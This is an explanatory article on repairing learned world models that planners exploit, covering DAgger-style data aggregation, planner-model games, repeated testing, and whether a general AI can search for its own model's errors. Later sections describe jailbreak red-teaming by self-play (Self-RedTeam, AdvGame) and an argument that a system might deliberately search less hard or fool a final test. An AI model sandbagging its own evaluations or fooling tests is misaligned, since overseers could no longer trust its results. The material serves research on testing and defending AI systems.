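average of J(π₁), …, J(π_N) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c H (ε_model + ε_regret)

J is a policy's true expected cost. ε_plan allows for imperfect planning, and ε_model is the best available single model's average error on all the data collected. c is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π′ visits a pair to how often ν does. H converts prediction errors into total cost and equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of costs per step, where γ is the discount factor.

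*No-regret* describes the last term. In each round, the learner commits to a model Mᵢ before it sees the next batch. Its regret is the amount by which its average error exceeds that of the best single model chosen in hindsight:

ε_regret = (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ(Mᵢ) − min_M (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ(M)

where Lᵢ is the error on batch i. A learner is no-regret if this difference shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. Refitting on all the data, with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too abruptly, achieves this for many simple kinds of model. The errors themselves can still be large. If every available model is poor, a no-regret learner will be about as poor as the best of them.

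Suppose costs range from 0 to 1 per step, γ is 0.9, c is 5, and the two error terms add up to 0.002. Then H is 90 and the last part of the bound is 0.9, while the highest possible total cost is 10. If γ is 0.99 instead, H rises to 9,900 and the same errors make the last part 99, while the highest possible total cost is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

### Why half the data comes from elsewhere

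The planner can lose to π′ because the model is too optimistic about the planner's own policy or too pessimistic about π′. Running the current policy exposes the optimistic errors but not the pessimistic ones. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a door is shut, the planner won't plan a route through it. Recordings of an expert going through the door can correct that error.

If π′ spends 20% of its time beside the door and ν only 2%, c is at least 10. If ν never includes the door, c is infinite and the guarantee doesn't cover π′.

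The exploration data also has to keep its share of the training data as more is collected. If a developer collected 100 exploration transitions once and then 99 batches of 100 from the planner, exploration would make up 1% of the data. Refitting could then produce a model that predicts the planner's own transitions better, even if it fits the exploration data poorly.

Using only exploration data has the opposite problem, because the planner tends to go where the model underestimates costs, and the data may hardly cover those places. Ross and Bagnell analyse a method they call Batch, which fits the model once to data from the exploration distribution ν and then plans. Its bound also depends on how far the resulting policy departs from ν, which nobody knows in advance.

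### Learning to fly a helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter whose state consists of 21 numbers. The first task was to hover while random forces pushed the helicopter. The model was linear, so it could only approximate the simulator's dynamics, especially in a version where the controls acted after a delay.

Ross and Bagnell tried three exploration distributions: small random departures from the desired flight path, an expert controller's flights, and the same expert's flights with noise added to its controls. In each version of the hovering task, Batch performed well with only one of the three. DAgger performed well with all three, given enough rounds, and eventually did better than the expert. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first and then stopped. They attribute this to the method's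 lack of further exploration.

The pattern was similar on a harder manoeuvre, in which the helicopter circles a point with its nose towards the centre. The initial model couldn't produce the manoeuvre at all.

### What the average leaves out

The guarantee limits the average cost over all the rounds, and therefore the cost of the best policy, but not the cost of the worst. If 99 policies each have a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 101, the average is only 2. Each policy's cost is itself an average over many runs, so a rare crash may barely affect it.

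Developers usually deploy the last policy because its model was trained on the most data. The last policy did well in the helicopter tests, but Ross and Bagnell guarantee good performance only if the distribution of states visited stabilizes from one policy to the next.

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives an example where this doesn't happen. A learner picks one number, x, and uses it for two actions. The first action moves the system from 0 to θx, where θ is a fixed property of the task, and the second action should equal the system's new position. The perfect choice is x = 0. After each round, an expert reports that the second action should have been θx, and the learner's next x is the average of all the reports. If θ is 10 and the learner starts at 1, its next choices are 10, 55 and 220. If θ is 0.5, they are 0.5, 0.375 and about 0.31,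 and they continue towards 0. The example concerns imitation rather than world models, but the loop has the same form. Whether it settles depends on how strongly each choice changes the next batch of data.

The guarantee also does not cover harm during data collection. Step 3 runs every intermediate policy on the real system, including policies that exploit the model's errors. Ross and Bagnell used a simulator and, in the hovering task, cut training flights short when the helicopter strayed too far.

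A self-driving car can't crash on public roads to collect training data, so *SAFER* stages failures in a simulator, using partly trained drivers and scripted disturbances, while an expert labels each state with the right action. The model later also trains on the planner's own driving, and every update includes some of the original data so that the model retains what it learned from that data. Because the failures are simulated, the simulator's quality limits how good the repair can be.

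### The cube that attached itself to the arm

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, tried repair with a learned planner called RP1. RP1 starts with one plan and revises it eight times, using the predicted cost and its slope, instead of sampling thousands of plans. The network that chooses the revisions is rewarded during training for a low predicted cost, so it can learn to exploit errors in the world model.

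Sommer and Schilling used the Cube task with two world models, LeWM and PLDM. When the arm's grasp missed the cube, LeWM could still predict that the cube would "magically" attach to the arm. They ran the trained planners for 3,600 episodes and mixed the results with an equal share of the original expert data. They then fine-tuned the world model on this mixture and retrained the planner. They did this twice for each world model and reported the round that did better on a separate set of problems.

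| World model | Success before | Success after | "Hard" score before | "Hard" score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The "hard" score comes from the same runs as the success rate. A robot that does nothing succeeds on 56% of these problems, so the score measures how much of the remaining 44 points the planner gains.

The evaluation used 150 problems for each of six trained planners, so LeWM's gain amounts to three or four extra successes and PLDM's to 12. Sommer and Schilling compared the repaired models only with the originals, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than from the failures in the new data. Success is also an indirect measure of repair. For example, Parthasarathy and colleagues' retraining improved DINO-WM's predictions on PushT but not the Adam planner's success rate.

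The second round raised PLDM's success rate from 83.25% to 90.33% on the problems used to choose between rounds, while LeWM's barely changed, going from 93.0% to 92.75%. Sommer and Schilling found that false grasps became much rarer in LeWM, but they do not establish when exploitation will recur.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used a physical humanoid robot to repair a world model. The robot's task was to lift a box by its handle. In the original model, one policy made the box teleport into the robot's hand, and another pulled it closer with an "invisible force". The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, added the recordings to the training data and fine-tuned the model. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for weak spots.

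The repairs took seven rounds and 4.4 hours of new data, on top of 16.5 hours of general play. The final policy lifted the box in eight out of ten attempts on the real robot. The repaired model no longer showed the two exploits, but ten attempts are far too few to rule out rarer exploits.

### Planner and model as two players

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat this process as a game. One player picks a policy π that maximizes the reward predicted by the model M. The other picks a model that minimizes the prediction error on data from that policy:

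policy player: max_π J(π, M)  model player: min_M error(M, data from π)

At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The model then predicts the current policy's behaviour well, and no other policy does better in the model. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that such a policy is close to the best one, up to an error term that reflects how badly the model predicts the best policy's behaviour.

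That term can be large. If the model wrongly represents the door as shut but is right about the first room, the planner keeps the robot there, and the data it collects match the model. This is an equilibrium in which the robot never reaches the next room. Starting the robot from a wide range of places, including beside the door, makes this less likely.

The players may also never reach an equilibrium. Suppose two routes, left and right, both actually take 5 minutes, and the planner picks whichever the model predicts is faster. Each refit uses only the latest batch, and the model predicts 2 minutes for any route missing from that batch. After a run on the left, the right looks faster, so the planner goes right. The next refit makes the left look faster, and the planner keeps alternating forever. If each refit uses both batches and the model can represent both routes, the cycle ends after two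 rounds.

In experiments on four simulated robot tasks, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when each player fully optimized against the other's latest choice. When both players took small steps, learning eventually worked but was slow. Learning was fast and stable when one player adapted quickly and the other slowly.

The model and the policy can be updated in two ways. In the first, the model refits fully to recent data while the policy takes small steps. In the second, the planner optimizes fully while the model changes slowly, because it refits on all the data so far. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm is of the second type, which also suits a planner like CEM that searches afresh each time. When the researchers changed the length of a robot arm halfway through training, the first type recovered faster. When they moved the goals instead, the second type recovered faster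 because its model was accurate over a wider area.

A more general theory covers any model whose deployment changes the data it later trains on. *Performative Prediction* (2023) proves that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge when the data respond more strongly.

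These results offer little reassurance about a neural world model, because they require a smooth, bowl-shaped training loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and because a planner can respond sharply to a small repair. If two routes have predicted costs of 3.00 and 3.01, changing one prediction by 0.02 can send the robot down a completely different route. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks after nine rounds of attack and defence, although the attacker there was searching for weaknesses rather than planning.

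### Testing again from zero

Since nobody can assume that one repair will be the last, the developer needs a test that can be repeated:

1. Freeze the model, the planner and all their settings.
2. Decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as a bad plan.
3. Draw starts and goals as they will occur in deployment, leaving out any that an earlier test or repair used.
4. Run the planner and execute its plans. If every run is clean, the limit from the rule of three applies to this version.
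5. If any run is bad, add the failures to the training data, repair the model, and return to step 1 with the count at zero.

The developer can rerun old failures as a quick check that the repair worked, but these runs don't count towards the limit because the model may have learned the answers to those problems without improving on others.

Repeating the test also gives a bad model more chances to pass by luck. If the true rate of bad plans is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 runs finds no bad plans about 5% of the time. If ten repairs in a row leave that rate unchanged, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten retests finds no bad plans.

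To correct for this, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass on the first test and halve that chance on each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5%. If the limit on the rate of bad plans is 0.1%, the first test requires about 3,700 clean runs, and each later test about 700 more than the one before. Most failed tests will be much shorter if the tester stops at the first bad plan. A model with a 1% rate of bad plans fails after 100 runs on average, though it may be worth continuing for a while to collect more failures for the next repair.

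## Can a general AI system be asked to attack its own world model?

A tester can make CEM search for model errors by replacing its score, but CEM contains no knowledge of the world it plans in. Some newer planners are general AI models that read a description of the situation and write a plan. The world model can also be a language model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system for automating research in which a language model predicts how proposed experiments will turn out. The system actually runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds the results to the records that the model reads, which checks the model on-policy and repairs it in one step.

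A tester can ask a general AI system in plain words to look for plans whose outcomes its world model predicts wrongly. The request leaves the weights unchanged, but that alone may not mean that the deployed system is testing itself.

### The same weights, another instruction

A language model proposes a plan a with probability

π_θ(a | s, I)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the situation and I for the instruction. "Get to the next room" and "find a plan that the model predicts wrongly" are two values of I, so they give two proposal distributions even though θ is the same. CEM's planner and error-hunter at least start from the same distribution and diverge only as they select. With a language model, the two searches can differ from the first candidate on. The same weights therefore don't guarantee the same reach.

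Even the placing of a sentence can matter. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake, such as a wrong answer to a simple sum, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The study then counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success when the mistake is the model's own) / (success when it is the user's)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that corrected 80% of the mistakes in users' messages would correct only 28% of the same mistakes in its own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% without changing the weights.

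Judgments of finished work shift in a similar way. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had language models write code patches and rate how likely each was to be correct. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same answer, mainly because it overrated failing patches. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. A tester should therefore give the hunter each plan and prediction in a fresh conversation.

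### Errors that the planner and the model share

Suppose one language model plans a delivery robot's routes and also predicts how they will go, but doesn't know that the building locks its inner doors at six. It sends the robot through one of them at seven. If the same model is asked to find errors in its predictions, it has no particular reason to test that door at both five and seven, so the missing knowledge that caused the error may also keep the model from finding it.

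Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. That share rises to 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8% at 0.36. A model that gives the same answers in both roles has a correlation of 1, so the share is 20%.

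The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who used simple classifiers to read the internal activations of 15 open models and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Yet pairing models from different families reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it raised them from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy can matter more than diversity. In the example above, cutting both error rates from 20% to 15% at a correlation of 0.36 would lower the joint error rate to 6.8%.

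*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about using a different model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models check solutions to nine kinds of problem and measured the *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of problems correctly and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. The two results are compatible, because Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model had written. A checker that reads a solution written by a similar model may also be persuaded by the reasoning.

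Lu and colleagues also found that logic and mathematics are easier to check than facts, since checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. A language model can probably detect that a predicted movement exceeds the robot's top speed, but it can't infer from the prediction alone that the doors lock at six.

Predicting real events is closer to what a world model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation typically reported for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation may come from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Using better models may not reduce the correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate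 models agree more often when both are wrong.

In all these studies, the models had to answer or judge without access to the truth. A hunter with a reference has an easier task. It only has to propose a plan that leads to the error, and the reference then shows that the prediction was wrong. The robot's hunter could find the locked door by trying every route at several times of day, even if it never suspected a lock. Shared blind spots are therefore most serious where the reference is impractical to use often and the hunter has to choose a few tests well.

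Without a reference, a tester can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model about a claim and its opposite separately. If the model accepts both "the robot will be past the door" and "the robot will still be in front of it", one answer must be wrong. In their tests, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' written answers both accepted. The method can't expose a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a world model would if it showed a gap in a solid wall.

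### Practice at finding faults

A system may also fail to find errors because it is bad at looking for them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes this problem in a model that writes mathematical proofs. When asked to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws.

They trained the model on both tasks at once. Leaving out a term for formatting, the reward was

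R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect scores 0. The same proof with a correct explanation of what is wrong scores 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. After this training, the model could usually identify the real problems in proofs it had failed to complete. The proof it rated highest out of 32 attempts was much better than the average attempt.

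In training, Shao and colleagues first rewarded the checking model for giving flawed proofs the same low score as human experts did, but the model could earn that reward while inventing the flaws it reported. They added another model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. A hunter rewarded for each suspected error would have the same incentive to invent errors, so a tester should reward only errors that the reference confirms.

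Tsui's results also suggest that practice matters. The data used to train ordinary chat models contains almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples cut the blind spot by 76%. But when Tsui presented mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, and practice at correcting mistakes wouldn't give them that knowledge.

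Researchers haven't settled how much a capable model gains from checking its own work. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) finds that models are typically better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a good one. Lu and colleagues found hardly any gain for the strongest reasoning models they tested, and suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older model families. If a planner already checks its work this way, it will have removed the errors it can easily find, and will have to find harder ones when told to search for more.

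### One language model as attacker and defender

The closest example of a system trained to search for its own errors comes from work on harmful text. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single language model to play both attacker and defender in a game. The model first rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

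The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same amount. Half the requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this training cut the success rate of a standard set of disguised harmful requests from 13.1% to 6.4%. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, cut it to 8.4%.

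The attacker's behavior is more relevant to world models. When the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A tester who trains a hunter against a frozen world model may likewise get thousands of examples of one error. Repairing the model between rounds, as Güzel and colleagues did in Minecraft, encourages the hunter to look for other errors.

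Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using the same weights for both roles. A model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted, they say, is necessarily unsafe as a defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also trains one model in both roles, acknowledges that the two rewards pull on the same weights but expects the model to reach a balance. Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. It also rewards the attacker differently and has the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one. This table shows how often attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on two benchmarks:

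| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, shared weights | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame with single scores | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| AdvGame with paired comparisons, attacker not trained to win | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvGame with paired comparisons, both trained | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, although its attacker has a different reward as well as separate weights. It improves on Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 points on HarmBench, so most of AdvGame's advantage there must come from something other than separate weights. The difference is much larger on WildJailbreak. Training also made the attacker good at finding successful attacks. With ten tries per request, it succeeded against the released model on 55.6% of HarmBench's test requests, in the same range as three purpose-built attack methods (45.0%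 to 61.6%).

These results carry over to world models only in part. A classifier can detect a harmful answer from its text, but it can't determine from a predicted route whether a door will be locked, so each round would need the reference. In the text game, the model can often recognize a harmful request once the disguise is removed, so the attacker mainly has to find a better disguise. Finding a world-model error may instead require a fact that the model doesn't have in either role.

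Self-RedTeam's theoretical guarantee would be of little use either. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if neither the attacker nor the defender can improve its play, the defender's answers are always safe, because otherwise the defender could do better by refusing. A world model's closest equivalent to refusing is to predict that "anything might happen", which is never wrong but is useless to a planner.

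On the other hand, Paulus and colleagues' objection to shared weights is weaker here. A model that can identify where its predictions fail can use that information to improve them, whereas the ability to write harmful attacks is dangerous in itself.

### Will the system try?

Paulus and colleagues had to replace one of their attackers, the standard version of Llama 3.1, because its safety training made it refuse to write attacks. They used a version without those refusals instead. A system asked to search for errors in its world model might also refuse, for example if the tester asks for plans that could make a chemical reactor exceed its pressure limit. A refusal is easy to notice, but if the system searches less hard than it could, the result looks the same as a thorough search that found no errors.

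*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that a system could have a reason to fool even a single final check if it knows it is being tested and has long-term aims of its own. It says this would probably be difficult, because the system would know little about the test and couldn't practise. Those obstacles are smaller when the system runs the test itself. The essay doesn't measure how often systems actually hold back or recognize a test.

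A monitor can also do worse in deployment than in testing even if it has no such aims. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when models rated work by other models or people, even when the conversation presented that work as the rating model's own. A developer who tested a self-checking system only on ready-made examples of this kind would therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work.

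A tester can measure the effort of a system searching for errors by planting some in a copy of the world model. If the tester plants 20 and the system finds 10 of them along with 30 real errors, it has probably found about half of the real ones, so about 30 remain. Finding few of the planted errors shows that the search is weak, whether from lack of skill or effort. A high rate is less informative, because people can plant only errors they have thought of, and a system that recognizes a planted error might report it while ignoring others.

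### Reasoning about where a model is weak

A general AI system also has a large advantage over CEM, which has to hit an error by chance before it can search near it. A system that can read could look at the Wall task's training data, notice that the stored positions change half as much as the images, and propose one long movement as a test.

Imgrund and colleagues' study of world models for terminal commands gives some idea of what this can achieve. The researchers chose seven areas where they expected the models to fail and had a freely available language model write 100 test scripts for each. The better of the two world models predicted the exact output of 48% of the scripts, and the other did so for 23%. Both tended to be too optimistic. The better one correctly predicted the outcome of 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. A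 planner would tend to choose commands affected by errors like these, because the errors make bad commands look safe.

The study doesn't show that a system can attack its own world model. People chose the weak areas, and the model that wrote the scripts wasn't one of those tested. The scripts include no ordinary commands for comparison, and some of the lowest scores came from scripts whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine that weren't available to the models.

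Two other systems let a language model work out what is wrong with a set of predictions. *WorldLLM* (2025) keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment, H, which a language model reads before making predictions. After an "experimenter" has collected new transitions, the system scores the hypotheses by how probable they make the observed results:

score(H) = Σ log P(s′ | s, a, H)

A language model then suggests revised hypotheses, and the system usually keeps those that score better. The experimenter can be rewarded where the predictions are changing, rather than where they are most wrong, which makes it less likely to keep observing pure noise.

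*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) deals more directly with things that a model leaves out. Ordinary statistical updating can only shift belief among existing candidate models. If all of them predict badly, the agent gives a language model the observations and prompts it for new kinds of model. In the delivery robot's case, a few failed evening trips might be enough for the language model to suggest a lock with a timer, but a person or a search would first have to send the robot out in the evening.

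General AI systems can find counterexamples that people have missed. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. He found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. But a person had chosen the claim to attack, and a computer could check the answer. An AI system looking for errors in a robot's world model would have to choose among countless predictions, and each check might take a real-world trial.

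The FAR.AI essay argues that a system is better placed to exploit itself than other systems of similar ability are, because it has some knowledge of its own weaknesses, though finding an exploit may be harder than recognizing one. A general AI system may therefore search more widely as a hunter than as a planner. It would consider power cuts, wet floors and doors that lock at six, which don't come up in planning an ordinary delivery. But if a route doesn't look suspicious, the hunter could skip it even though the planner uses it every day. Giving the hunter a record of the planner's plans would make this less likely.
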